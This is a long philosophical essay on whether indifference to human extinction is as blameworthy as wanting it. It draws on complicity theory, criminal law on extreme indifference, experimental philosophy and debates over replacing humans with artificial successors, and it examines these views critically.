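Consequentialists think whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, or on those the person should expect. Most of them deny that killing is in itself worse than letting someone die, or that wanting the death makes either one worse, because a boy who drowns loses the same life whether his cousin pushed him under or watched, and whether or not anyone wanted him dead.

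Bennett also argues that doing and allowing differ only in how many alternatives you had. You bring about a result if most of the other things you could have done would not have led to it, and you allow it if most of them would have. If you pour salt on a slug, you kill it, since nearly anything else you might have done would have spared it. Leaving it in the path of a car only allows its death, since nearly all your other options would have left it there too. Bennett thinks the number of alternatives has no moral importance, and that killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid.

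For a consequentialist, a harm that Ruth fails to prevent counts as much as one that Paul causes. Suppose again that his talks raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that she could lower it by the same amount if she spent a year campaigning. With 8.3 billion people alive, his talks cause 8,300 expected deaths, and her campaigning would prevent as many. Unless Ruth does something better with the year, spending it at home is as bad as giving Paul's talks.

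This is the clearest way to defend the equating claim as a claim about conduct, but it implies far more than Torres needs. On this view, a neighbour who loves humanity and could have campaigned as effectively as Ruth does as much harm as she does if he spends the year gardening instead. If Ruth did campaign, because she objects to the killing, she would act much better than he does despite her indifference. And a consequentialist who thought the successors' happiness outweighed all those deaths would have to prefer Paul's talks to Ruth's campaign.

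### What an advocate does

Most obviously, Paul tries to change people's minds. He also affects people who already agreed with him but were ashamed to admit it. Once a respected speaker has publicly defended extinction, these people may find it easier to defend it themselves, fund it or take a job that furthers it. If Paul puts them in touch with one another, he creates a group that can do things its members could not do alone.

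Ruth could do some of this without meaning to. If she were a famous engineer and told an interviewer that it makes no difference whether humans survive, a minister might conclude that the risk of extinction didn't justify regulation. She might even do more damage than Paul, whose talks could alarm people into opposing him. Someone who publicises her indifference is therefore responsible for the likely effects of her words, unlike someone who keeps it to herself. But she still hasn't urged anyone to do anything, and a listener who wants to protect people can agree that the survival of the species makes no difference and still protect them.

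How wrong Paul's advocacy is depends partly on whether he asks people to stop having children, which they are entitled to do, or to release a virus. It also depends on the setting. John Stuart Mill thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker might deserve punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A philosopher who defends extinction in a journal gives readers time to find the mistake. There would be much less time if Paul made the same case to resentful virologists who had access to a laboratory.

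### Bystanders, funders and builders

Greta shares Ruth's indifference, but she also has a large fortune and invests some of it in Hugo's laboratory. She won't kill anyone herself, but she might be complicit, meaning involved in a wrong that someone else commits.

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) examines Christopher Kutz's theory that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company uses some of them in landmines. Another is Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but does research for the US Defense Department in a university lab. She protests that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

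By this standard, Hugo can't excuse himself by saying he only designs the chips. Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on what people like Miriam could believe about themselves, since some people are very good at self-deception. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job as harmless fits the aims and rules of the organisation she works for. By her test, Hugo's excuse would be much better if his company had set out to make medical software and produced successors by accident.

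Kutz's principle is harder to apply to Greta, because she may intend only to make money. Lawson (2013) would extend it to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, which would include Greta if she knows what the laboratory is doing.

Lepora and Goodin hold in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity requires a contribution to the wrong. People are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, know that it is wrong, and know that they are contributing or are at fault for not knowing. They don't have to want the wrong to happen. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of the book, adds that even deliberately overlooking a wrong may fall short of complicity, because it may contribute nothing. This account clears Ruth of complicity, but not Greta or Hugo.

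Lepora and Goodin think blame for complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is (B), how responsible the helper is for helping (R), how much the help contributes (C) and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose (P). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns this into a formula: blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P). The numbers below are invented, for a case in which the successors kill everyone.

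| | R | B | C | P | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who does nothing | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Not complicit |
| Greta, who funds the laboratory | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hugo, who builds the successors | 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| Paul, who campaigns for extinction | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |

Hugo deserves as much blame as Paul here because he contributes six times as much, which offsets Paul's worse purpose. With different numbers, one would deserve more blame than the other. The formula also, oddly, adds as much blame for sharing a shoplifter's purpose as for sharing a murderer's.

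If humans died out because everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be no main wrong for anyone to be complicit in. B would be zero, and Hugo's score would fall from 6 to zero however much his successors had influenced people's decisions. His contribution matters a great deal, but only if there is a main wrong, as we would expect from Kagan's objection to Rachels.

Hugo might also be more than an accomplice. Complicity requires another wrongdoer, and the successors might not understand right and wrong. If they don't, he would be the wrongdoer himself, like a man who releases a tiger in a school.

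### Whether one person makes a difference

Hugo may reply that another engineer would soon replace him if he resigned, but that doesn't excuse him. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and the fact that Hans would have done it doesn't make that any less wrong.

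Kutz takes a similar view of the airmen who bombed Dresden, each of whom could say that the raid would have killed as many people without him. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen, unlike someone at home in Iowa, still have a lasting moral connection to the 35,000 deaths. This connection calls for regret and perhaps some effort to make amends.

Consequentialists can't give this answer, because they judge Hugo by the difference he makes. But they can question whether he makes none. His replacement might be slower or more careful, and his resignation might persuade others to leave. If his resigning lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a hundred million, it would still save 83 lives on average. Greta could apply the same reasoning before assuming that another investor would replace her money.

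Hugo might protest that if such tiny chances count, everything anyone does is dangerous. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a similar objection to the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Even a trip to the shops could lead to somebody's death centuries later, so people who hold this view should apparently do as little as possible. The trip might also save somebody, but Mogensen and MacAskill deny that doing good has the same special importance as doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the act raises someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. A trip to the shops generally doesn't raise anyone's risk of dying centuries from now, whereas building successors that will probably kill people raises everyone's risk.

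Ruth has a better claim that her indifference changed nothing, as long as it doesn't affect what she says or does. She can't say the same about her failure to help. One letter to a member of parliament would probably achieve nothing, but parliament is unlikely to act if nobody writes. Ruth can fairly be criticised for not writing, and so can her neighbour, who wants humanity to last for ever and intends to write but hasn't.

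## Whether indifference is as blameworthy as wanting extinction

Ruth and her neighbour both fail to write to parliament, but some people would think worse of Ruth because her neighbour at least wants humanity to last. They would be blaming Ruth for her attitude, and presumably they would blame Paul for a worse one.

### What blame responds to

If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether he slipped, didn't care that your hand was there or wanted to hurt you. The philosopher P. F. Strawson used this example in a 1962 essay to argue that resentment responds to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We stop resenting the man once we learn that somebody pushed him. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi sums up such excuses as "the will was not ill", a slogan she admits is imperfect. A man who treads on your hand because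 he doesn't care about you has no such excuse, even though he doesn't want to hurt you.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly accounts for this man's case by holding that people deserve blame for wrongs that show either ill will or too little moral concern. On this view, Ruth can't clear herself just by pointing out that she wishes nobody harm, because she also has to care enough.

"Indifferent" has two meanings, so calling Ruth indifferent doesn't necessarily mean she doesn't care. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014) distinguishes having no preference, as between watching television and going for a walk, from caring too little about something, such as other people's rights. Concern comes in degrees, so a person can be extremely indifferent in the second sense, but nobody can have an extreme lack of preference.

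Neither Ruth nor her colleague Carl has a preference about whether humans live on beside the successors, so they would give a pollster the same answer about the survival of the species. Ruth's indifference is compatible with caring a great deal about people. Carl is indifferent only because he doesn't care what happens to anyone after his own death, so he also wouldn't mind if the successors killed everybody a year after his funeral.

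### Indifference as a vice

Hurka (2010) holds in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* that virtue is having the right attitudes to good and evil things. It is virtuous to love what is good and hate what is evil, and vicious to do the reverse. Malice is the love of an evil, such as another person's pain.

Hurka considers complete indifference to another person's intense suffering callous, and therefore a vice, even though neither loving nor hating an evil is halfway between malice and virtue and so might seem neutral. He also thinks hatred of an evil can be so mild that it is callous, as when a soldier who liberates a concentration camp feels only as distressed as he would about a friend's hangnail.

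Hurka doesn't directly rank malice and indifference, but his account implies that malice is worse when both are about the same evil. Ideally, we hate evils in proportion to how bad they are. An indifferent person has none of the hatred that the evil deserves, and a malicious person is even further from the right attitude, because he likes the evil.

The comparison is less obvious when the evils differ in size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evil of size 100 deserves 100 units of hatred. Someone who hates it by only 30 units falls short by 70, and someone who enjoys it by 30 units falls short by 130.

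| | Size of the evil | Attitude to it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office worker who is pleased that a rival missed his bus | 1 | Enjoys it by 5 | 6 |
| The soldier who feels as he would about a hangnail | 1,000 | Hates it by 1 | 999 |
| A soldier who feels nothing | 1,000 | Indifferent | 1,000 |
| A guard who enjoyed working at the camp | 1,000 | Enjoys it by 500 | 1,500 |

The guard is worse than either soldier, but both soldiers are far worse than the office worker. Hurka's examples also suggest that indifference to a great evil can be worse than malice towards a small one, though he doesn't make that comparison himself. He thinks laughing heartily at a mildly malicious joke can be good on balance, but nobody would say that about the soldier's reaction to the camp.

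This scale doesn't work well for evils as large as human extinction. No one can feel grief in proportion to 8.3 billion deaths, so someone who wept for a month would fall short by almost as much as someone who felt nothing. Measuring the shortfall as a fraction of the evil doesn't solve the problem, because indifference to a hangnail would then be as bad as indifference to a concentration camp. A better scale would make indifference worse as the evil grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts. It would also give more weight to what people are prepared to do than to how strongly they feel.

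If the successors were going to kill everyone, Ruth would be horrified and Carl wouldn't mind, so only Carl would have the vice Hurka describes. If humans died out because nobody wanted children, neither would mind. That would be a fault only if the end of the species were bad even when equally valuable successors remained. If it would not be bad, Ruth has nothing to be callous about. If it would, she lacks a regret she ought to feel, but Paul is further from the right attitude because he wants it to happen.

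Paul's reasons matter too. If he wants humans gone because he hates them, he is malicious. But if he agrees with Benatar that coming into existence seriously harms people, he may want extinction out of compassion, to spare them suffering, even if he is badly mistaken about what would help them. Wanting extinction is therefore not always a sign of ill will, and a compassionate Paul could easily be a better person than Carl.

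### When criminal law treats indifference as murder

Simons points out that philosophers have paid much more attention to whether people are to blame than to how much. Criminal law has to grade blame because it sets punishments. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four states of mind. According to *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, about two-thirds of US states have adopted at least parts of the Code.

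| State of mind | The killer's attitude to the death | Usual crime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He aims to cause it | Murder |
| Knowledge | He knows it is practically certain | Murder |
| Recklessness | He knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | He should have noticed that risk but didn't | Negligent homicide |

The Code makes an exception for reckless killers whose recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and treats them as guilty of murder. Typical examples are firing a gun into an occupied house and playing Russian roulette with someone else. New York uses a similar idea called depraved indifference. New York Courts' *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* (2012) tells jurors that a person with this state of mind doesn't intend to cause serious harm but doesn't care whether it happens. It also cites a ruling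 that this can make someone "as culpable as one whose conscious objective is to kill".

That ruling is the best support criminal law offers for the claim that indifference is as blameworthy as wanting extinction. The official commentary on the Code goes further and says that deliberate killing is so serious precisely because it shows extreme indifference to human life. Simons rejects this explanation. In his view, a person who kills on purpose commits himself to an evil, while a person who knowingly kills as a side effect gives other people's rights far too little weight. These are different faults, even if they sometimes deserve the same punishment.

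American states don't always punish killing out of indifference and intentional killing equally. According to *§ 31.05 Murder*, states that divide murder into degrees almost always put extreme-indifference murder in the second degree. Colorado is an exception. Its statute, included in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, makes it first-degree murder to kill by knowingly creating a grave risk of death with extreme indifference to "human life generally". That law fits Hugo, who builds successors that he expects to kill everyone, much better than it fits Ruth.

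An example from the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein suggests that indifference can even be worse than purpose. One woman sets fire to her house to kill the man asleep inside and collect his life insurance. Another burns down her house to collect the insurance on the building. She knows that the man asleep inside will certainly die, and that he would have left if she had waited an hour. Only the first woman needs the man to die, and she may deeply regret it, while the second would rather let him die than wait an hour.

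Simons agrees that the second woman seems worse but thinks this is because her reason for not waiting is trivial. If the second woman could collect the money only by burning the house immediately, and regretted the death as much as the first woman did, the first would be more to blame. Purpose is therefore worse than knowledge when other things are equal, but other things often aren't equal in real life.

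Ruth would give up the entire human future for one artificial mind's pleasant afternoon, which sounds much like refusing to wait an hour. But the arsonist burns a man to death, while nobody in Ruth's example suffers or dies early. Hugo is more like the arsonist, especially if he could make the successors safe with another year of work and can't be bothered. He might then be more to blame than Paul, who could at least have a reason he considers important.

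German and Dutch law also punish some reckless people as severely as deliberate wrongdoers, if they "accepted" the harm they risked. Simons calls this test notoriously vague. It could apply both to someone who is indifferent to human extinction and to someone who dreads it but builds the successors anyway because he thinks extinction is inevitable. The second person plainly has more good will, though the harm to his victims would be the same.

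Extreme-indifference murder requires the killer to have done something dangerous. In New York, pushing a young child into water and walking away can be enough, but leaving a victim to die is not enough on its own. Ruth has not put anyone in danger. Simons also argues that courts should ignore attitudes that made no difference to what a person did. If a reckless driver secretly hoped that a pedestrian would die, but drove no more dangerously because of it, he should receive the same punishment as any other equally reckless driver.

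People can blame one another for many things that courts can't punish. Simons imagines that his son accidentally runs over a neighbour's cat, finds the mangled body funny and posts a picture of it on Facebook. Simons would reproach him much more severely for being amused than for the accident. Carl could therefore deserve blame for not caring whether billions of people die, even if he never harms anyone. Ruth could also deserve blame for her attitude, but the law on extreme indifference gives no reason to think she does, because it concerns people who don't care about human lives.

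### Genocide and the wish to destroy a group

The law of genocide distinguishes more sharply between wanting a result and not caring about it. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, people commit genocide only if they intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". A mining company that wanted only the gold under a small people's land could knowingly poison their only source of water and kill all of them without committing genocide.

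If humanity counted as a group under the Convention, the same rule would separate Paul, who wants there to be no humans, from Hugo, who has no such wish. The Convention also lets courts punish direct and public incitement to genocide, so a speaker who urged an audience to wipe out a protected group could be guilty even if nobody acted. But humanity as a whole isn't a protected group, and a speaker who only asks people to have no children isn't inciting anyone to kill.

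The intent requirement supports the claim that Paul and Hugo commit different wrongs, but it doesn't show that Paul's is worse. Mass killing can also amount to extermination, a crime against humanity that doesn't require an intention to destroy a group. The International Criminal Court can impose life imprisonment for either genocide or extermination. The legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt has argued that even for genocide, it should sometimes be enough that the killers knew their campaign would destroy the group.

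### How people judge someone who doesn't care

Most people in one well-known experiment thought that an indifferent man had caused harm intentionally. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the experiment, in which 78 people in a Manhattan park were given a short story. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment.

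Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman was just as uninterested in the environment in that version, but 77% of those readers said he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into enemy fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When his order took soldiers out of enemy fire, 70% said he had not moved them out intentionally. Across the two experiments, people rated blame at 4.8 out of 6 on average when the side effect was bad, but praise at only 1.4 when it was good.

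Researchers have found the same pattern with other stories, cultures and age groups, according to *The Knobe Effect*. They agree less about what it means. McGuire (2014) argues that it is an artefact of the experiments, which may show only how people talk about imaginary cases. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, point out that Knobe's abstract summary of the chairman's case differs significantly from the story people read. In the story, the chairman dismisses a colleague's warning, and readers may have disliked him for that.

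If people judged Hugo as they judged the chairman, most would say that he had wiped out humanity intentionally, even though he didn't want to. But these experiments can't show that people blame indifference as much as desire, because Knobe didn't include a chairman who wanted to harm the environment. We also can't infer much about Ruth from them, because she hasn't started any programme.

A later study, *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), did compare people who wanted a harm with people who only foresaw or risked it. It used 150 very short stories about a man named John, with five versions of each of 30 events. In one event, John drops planks on a bike trail and causes two cyclists to crash. Across the five versions, he acts purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. The harm ranged from very minor damage, such as spilling coffee on junk mail,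 to death.

In the first experiment, 196 Americans read 30 of the stories and rated how much punishment John deserved on a scale from 0 to 9, without seeing any legal definitions. They gave the highest ratings when he caused the harm on purpose. They gave lower and about equal ratings to knowing and reckless harm, followed by negligent harm and then blameless accidents. Their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 events, and in one of those they rated reckless harm higher. When the researchers asked other people about blame instead of punishment, they found the same pattern.

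Another 201 people tried to match the stories to the Code's definitions, which they could consult as they read. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

These results suggest that most people would blame Paul more than Hugo if both caused the same deaths. They also suggest that it would matter little to people whether Hugo was certain that humans would die or merely thought it likely. This could be because people have trouble telling the two states of mind apart. The states may still be distinct, since Jones, Montague and Yaffe report in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* that brain activity differed between people acting knowingly and people acting recklessly.

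In a fifth of the reckless stories, John was aware that harm was likely but "simply doesn't care". If readers punished him heavily for that indifference, it might partly explain why they punished reckless harm as heavily as knowing harm. Someone could test this by comparing a version in which John doesn't care about the risk with one in which he worries about it but goes ahead anyway.

### Indifference as a considered view

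Ruth might object that comparing her with Carl, the chairman or an arsonist is unfair. She has thought carefully about a world without humans, while Carl has never cared enough to think about it.

Simons offers an example that supports her. One manufacturer studies a product's safety thoroughly but wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. Another is in such a hurry to sell the product that it doesn't research the risks. Simons thinks the first is less culpable, even though it knows more about the danger. Parents can also do a child terrible harm while trying to look after it, and New York's highest court made a similar distinction in the case of parents whose choice of food had left their child severely malnourished. According to New York Courts, the court reduced their conviction to a lesser assault because there was too little evidence of depraved indifference.

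But people can think carefully and still show very little concern for others. Slave owners wrote learned defences of slavery. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that an ancient Hittite lord who bought slaves, in a society where everyone took slavery for granted, may not have been to blame, since he wasn't at fault for failing to see that it was wrong. Arpaly thinks a sincere moral belief is a much weaker excuse. She judges people by whether they respond to the things that make actions right or wrong, whatever they believe about morality. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helps him anyway. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he has come to see Jim as a person. A slave owner with an elaborate theory may likewise deserve blame because he fails to see the people he enslaves as people.

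By Arpaly's standard, Ruth deserves credit for caring about living people, but little for having a theory. An engineer with an equally careful theory that happy machines would justify billions of deaths would deserve no such credit.

We can test Ruth's concern by seeing how she responds to unwelcome information. Hurka points out that someone who really cares about other people's pain will look for signs of it. In a variation on the arsonist example, Simons imagines a woman who turns off the video feed from her house because she doesn't want to know whether anyone will die in the fire. If Ruth avoids Torres's warnings because they might spoil her hopes for artificial minds, she is doing something similar.

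She could also ask herself whether she would be just as calm if other, equally happy minds replaced the artificial minds she hopes for. If so, she is applying her principle consistently. If she would be heartbroken, she may care less about humans than she thinks, and may have chosen a theory that excuses this.

Even if Ruth passes both tests, other people may find her attitude hurtful. A linguist might be kind to every speaker of a dying language but not mind whether anyone speaks it in a hundred years. The speakers might reasonably think him cold, because he doesn't value something they love. They would have a much stronger complaint against a governor who wanted to stamp the language out. The linguist could answer the complaint against him by helping the speakers keep the language alive because it matters to them, and Ruth could likewise support human survival because it matters to other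 people.

But if careful thought is a defence for Ruth, Paul can use it too. Suppose he opposes killing anyone but has concluded, after years of study and out of compassion, that people should stop having children. He might deserve no more blame than Ruth, and perhaps neither deserves any. In that case they would be equally blameworthy only because neither was to blame. A supporter of the Gaia Liberation Front who had studied for just as long couldn't use this defence, because his study wouldn't show that he cared about the people he wanted to infect.

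## Whether human survival matters if equally valuable successors exist

Ruth needs an excuse for her indifference only if it is a mistake. If the world loses nothing of value when artificial minds replace humans, then it is correct to have no preference about human survival.

A fair test case has to leave out everything Ruth already objects to. In one such case, the slow replacement, every couple freely decides to have one child. Each generation is half the size of the one before, so a population of 8.3 billion shrinks to one person in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. For each child that people don't have, they create a conscious artificial mind whose life is just as happy. Nobody dies early, and the last human dies of old age among artificial friends.

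### An argument for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can create beings with better lives. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant traits they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution promoted traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so people grow old, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly.
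3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial minds would get more wellbeing out of them than humans do.
5. Dying out gradually would cost the people alive at the time comparatively little.

Therefore, we should let our species die out and leave its resources to artificial minds.

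Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it to a more familiar one, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, for example by heating the planet. Climate policy affects which people meet and have children, so the people born into a hotter world would not have existed in a cooler one, and can't say that the heating made them worse off. If heating the planet is still wrong, Shiller thinks the reason must be that it leads to less wellbeing overall. He sees no good reason why we should avoid lower levels of wellbeing but needn't choose higher ones. He adds that nearly every important policy does some good and some harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. This last point shows that future benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms, since someone could give them half the weight and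 still approve of most policies.

His proposal is gentler than it sounds. He rejects force and suicide, says nobody should be barred from having children, and leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just "the good and decent thing". He would even accept keeping "a token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, which is a large concession because humanity would then not be extinct.

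In the slow replacement, the successors are no happier than humans. If they also use as many resources, Shiller's argument gives no reason either to replace humans or to keep them, so Ruth is right to be indifferent. But if the successors became happier or needed less energy, the same premises would favour replacement. A person who is indifferent because they think only wellbeing matters, and who shares Shiller's forecast, should therefore agree with Shiller.

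### Counting everyone's wellbeing equally

*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) defends the view that humanity's future is valuable only because of the wellbeing of the people in it. If the same is true of artificial minds, slowly replacing humans with them makes the world no better or worse, since total wellbeing stays the same.

The usual reason for giving species no moral weight is that feelings matter whoever has them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many philosophers think a being has moral status if and only if it can have good or bad experiences. According to one popular version, equally intense pains of equal length count equally, whether a human or a mouse feels them. On this view, preferring humans to artificial minds that feel just as much looks like preferring one's own race.

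This is a good argument against giving an artificial mind's pain less weight than a human's. It doesn't show that nothing is lost in the slow replacement, because someone can think a rhino's pain matters as much as a goat's and still be sorry when the last rhino dies.

The successors must also be as valuable as the case supposes. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have suggested preparing AI successors as insurance against a catastrophe that wipes humans out, and they seem to allow that these successors might not be conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, doubts that a future without consciousness would be worth much. It asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even with extraordinary skill at chess or the piano. It also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep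 advancing science and culture with no one there to experience it.

Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. Suppose people are 90% sure that the successors are conscious, and suppose the successors' lives are worthless if they aren't. The slow replacement then loses a tenth of the future's expected value. Ruth would have a reason to want humans to survive, since they are the only intelligent beings that everyone agrees are conscious. Her indifference would be correct only if she were certain that the successors were conscious, which she may never be.

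### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going: to maximise the number of happy lives, and to respond properly to humanity's final value, its value for its own sake. He favours the second. As Fanciullo explains, Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, cultures and great works of art, and thinks anyone who properly appreciates such things will want them to survive. But Frick also wants humanity to flourish, and he thinks very bad future lives could outweigh or cancel the reason to continue.

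If Frick is right, the slow replacement involves a loss, even though the artificial minds may have final value. If Venice sank and people built an equally beautiful city somewhere else, we could love the new city and still be sorry about Venice. A future with both humans and successors would keep both valuable things, so Ruth would be wrong to rank it equal to a future with only successors.

She might ask what exactly has this value. Finneron-Burns points out that Frick ends his paper by asking what "the survival of humanity" means but gives no positive answer. If artificial minds sang our songs and continued our science, humanity might in some sense have survived, and then nothing of final value would have disappeared.

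Fanciullo raises a different problem. If humanity has final value, its continuing could be better than extinction even when most people's lives would not be worth living. For example, a future might contain 496 lives that are just worth living, scored +1 each, and 504 that are just not worth living, scored −1 each. Their wellbeing adds up to −8, but if humanity's final value adds 10, the total is +2. Defenders of final value could say that it counts only when overall wellbeing is positive, but then slightly improving a single life could add the whole 10. Fanciullo considers restrictions like this arbitrary.

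Fanciullo's objection matters if future lives are likely to be bad, or if we need to know how much wellbeing to give up for humanity's sake. But all the lives in the slow replacement are good. If humanity has any final value, and keeping some humans requires no sacrifice, then keeping them is better.

### What people need from those who come after them

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live out their lives normally, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many would lose interest in what they now do. For example, a scientist might see little point in starting research on a cancer treatment that won't be ready for decades. In *Death and the Afterlife*, an extract from his book published in Boston Review, he concludes that our own survival matters less to us, in one specific sense, than the survival of humanity.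 He argues that if people thought the species would soon disappear, they would find it much harder to value other things and to lead "value-laden lives".

Dying out could greatly harm the last generations even if nobody died early, because it might leave them with little to live for. This bears on Shiller's fifth premise. Shiller replies that these generations would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. If artificial beings slowly replaced humans, a mathematician's proofs would still have readers. But a cancer researcher would have fewer and fewer patients to help, and a couple who hoped for a long line of descendants would know the line was going to end. Danaher's answer therefore works best for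 projects that any kind of mind could take up.

Scheffler's asteroid also arrives almost at once, while the slow replacement takes a thousand years. Most of us already believe humans will die out one day, and we still plant trees. With slow replacement, the despair he describes would come much later, if at all. The 25th generation, with only about 250 people, might well feel it. But Ruth cares about those people too, and can support human survival for their sake without thinking that a world without humans would be worse.

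Scheffler also thinks the value of humanity itself is a reason, independent of what people need, to extend the chain of human generations under conditions in which people can flourish. Frick holds a similar view, and Fanciullo criticises both views in the same way.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when more valuable replacements are available. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not merely for the amount of value in it. Someone who loves a painting this way won't swap it for a slightly better one. A person can also value something, such as a grandmother's ring, because of its special relation to them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen also argues that we should accept some things as given, without trying to shape them.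 The review adds that the bias is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

Cohen contradicts Ruth more directly than Frick does, because he denies that two things of equal value are interchangeable. Since the successors in the slow replacement are no better than humans, even a very weak bias toward keeping what already exists would count against the replacement. However, everyone alive at the start lives out their life, but the species ends. Cohen's argument therefore applies only if the species, or the human way of life, is one of the particular things worth keeping.

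Mogensen expects that people who want to conserve humanity will define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive now. By that definition, the slow replacement would be a loss, but so would a future in which our own descendants gradually became very unlike us. Others care more about which values will govern the future than about who will hold them. Mogensen suggests that it matters to these people whether the successors' values came from ours through changes we could endorse, and that successors with such values might count as human in the relevant sense.

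A critic might say that Cohen has mistaken affection for a principle. We wouldn't want to exchange our friends for people we would get on with better, but perhaps that only shows how love affects our preferences. Cohen thinks that valuing a particular thing is different from having a personal tie to it. That is hard to test, because we have grown attached to most of the things we know well enough to value as particular things.

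Cohen's bias also isn't specific to humans. Once artificial minds exist, they are existing valuable things too, and the same objection would apply to scrapping them to make room for more humans. When humans and successors both exist, his reasoning favours keeping both.

### Siding with one's own kind

Some people defend human survival without claiming that humans have any special value. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who come to manage the Earth. They learn our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until somebody removes us. Williams thinks a human who hears their case still has to face the question "Which side are you on?", and he doesn't try to prove that the aliens have miscounted the harms and benefits. In his view, caring especially about other humans is part of the outlook from which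 we judge anything, and it needs no justification from outside that outlook.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines hostile aliens who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder, would side with the humans. Alexander compares this to Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, and thinks it would be very strange to call them racist. He is right about that, but his aliens are murderers, and people may resist murderers of any species. The slow replacement involves no invaders, and if anyone is ending the species, it is the humans who have only one child.

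Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, admits that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She could accept a very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed the change. To illustrate the difference, she imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks that is quite unlike chimpanzees evolving into humans.

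The slow replacement involves no sterilisation, so it lacks the most repellent part of her example. But she would still prefer a future that belonged to her descendants, and the successors are not her descendants.

One commenter on Panickssery's essay objects that people also have a natural urge to hurt their opponents, which they try to suppress, so a preference isn't good just because it comes naturally. That is true, but people who think about both impulses usually reject the urge to hurt and stand by their love for their families. The same commenter thinks people could come to love artificial minds as they love grandchildren, but would want to meet such successors before accepting them. If people did come to love them, an argument like Panickssery's would begin to support protecting the successors too.

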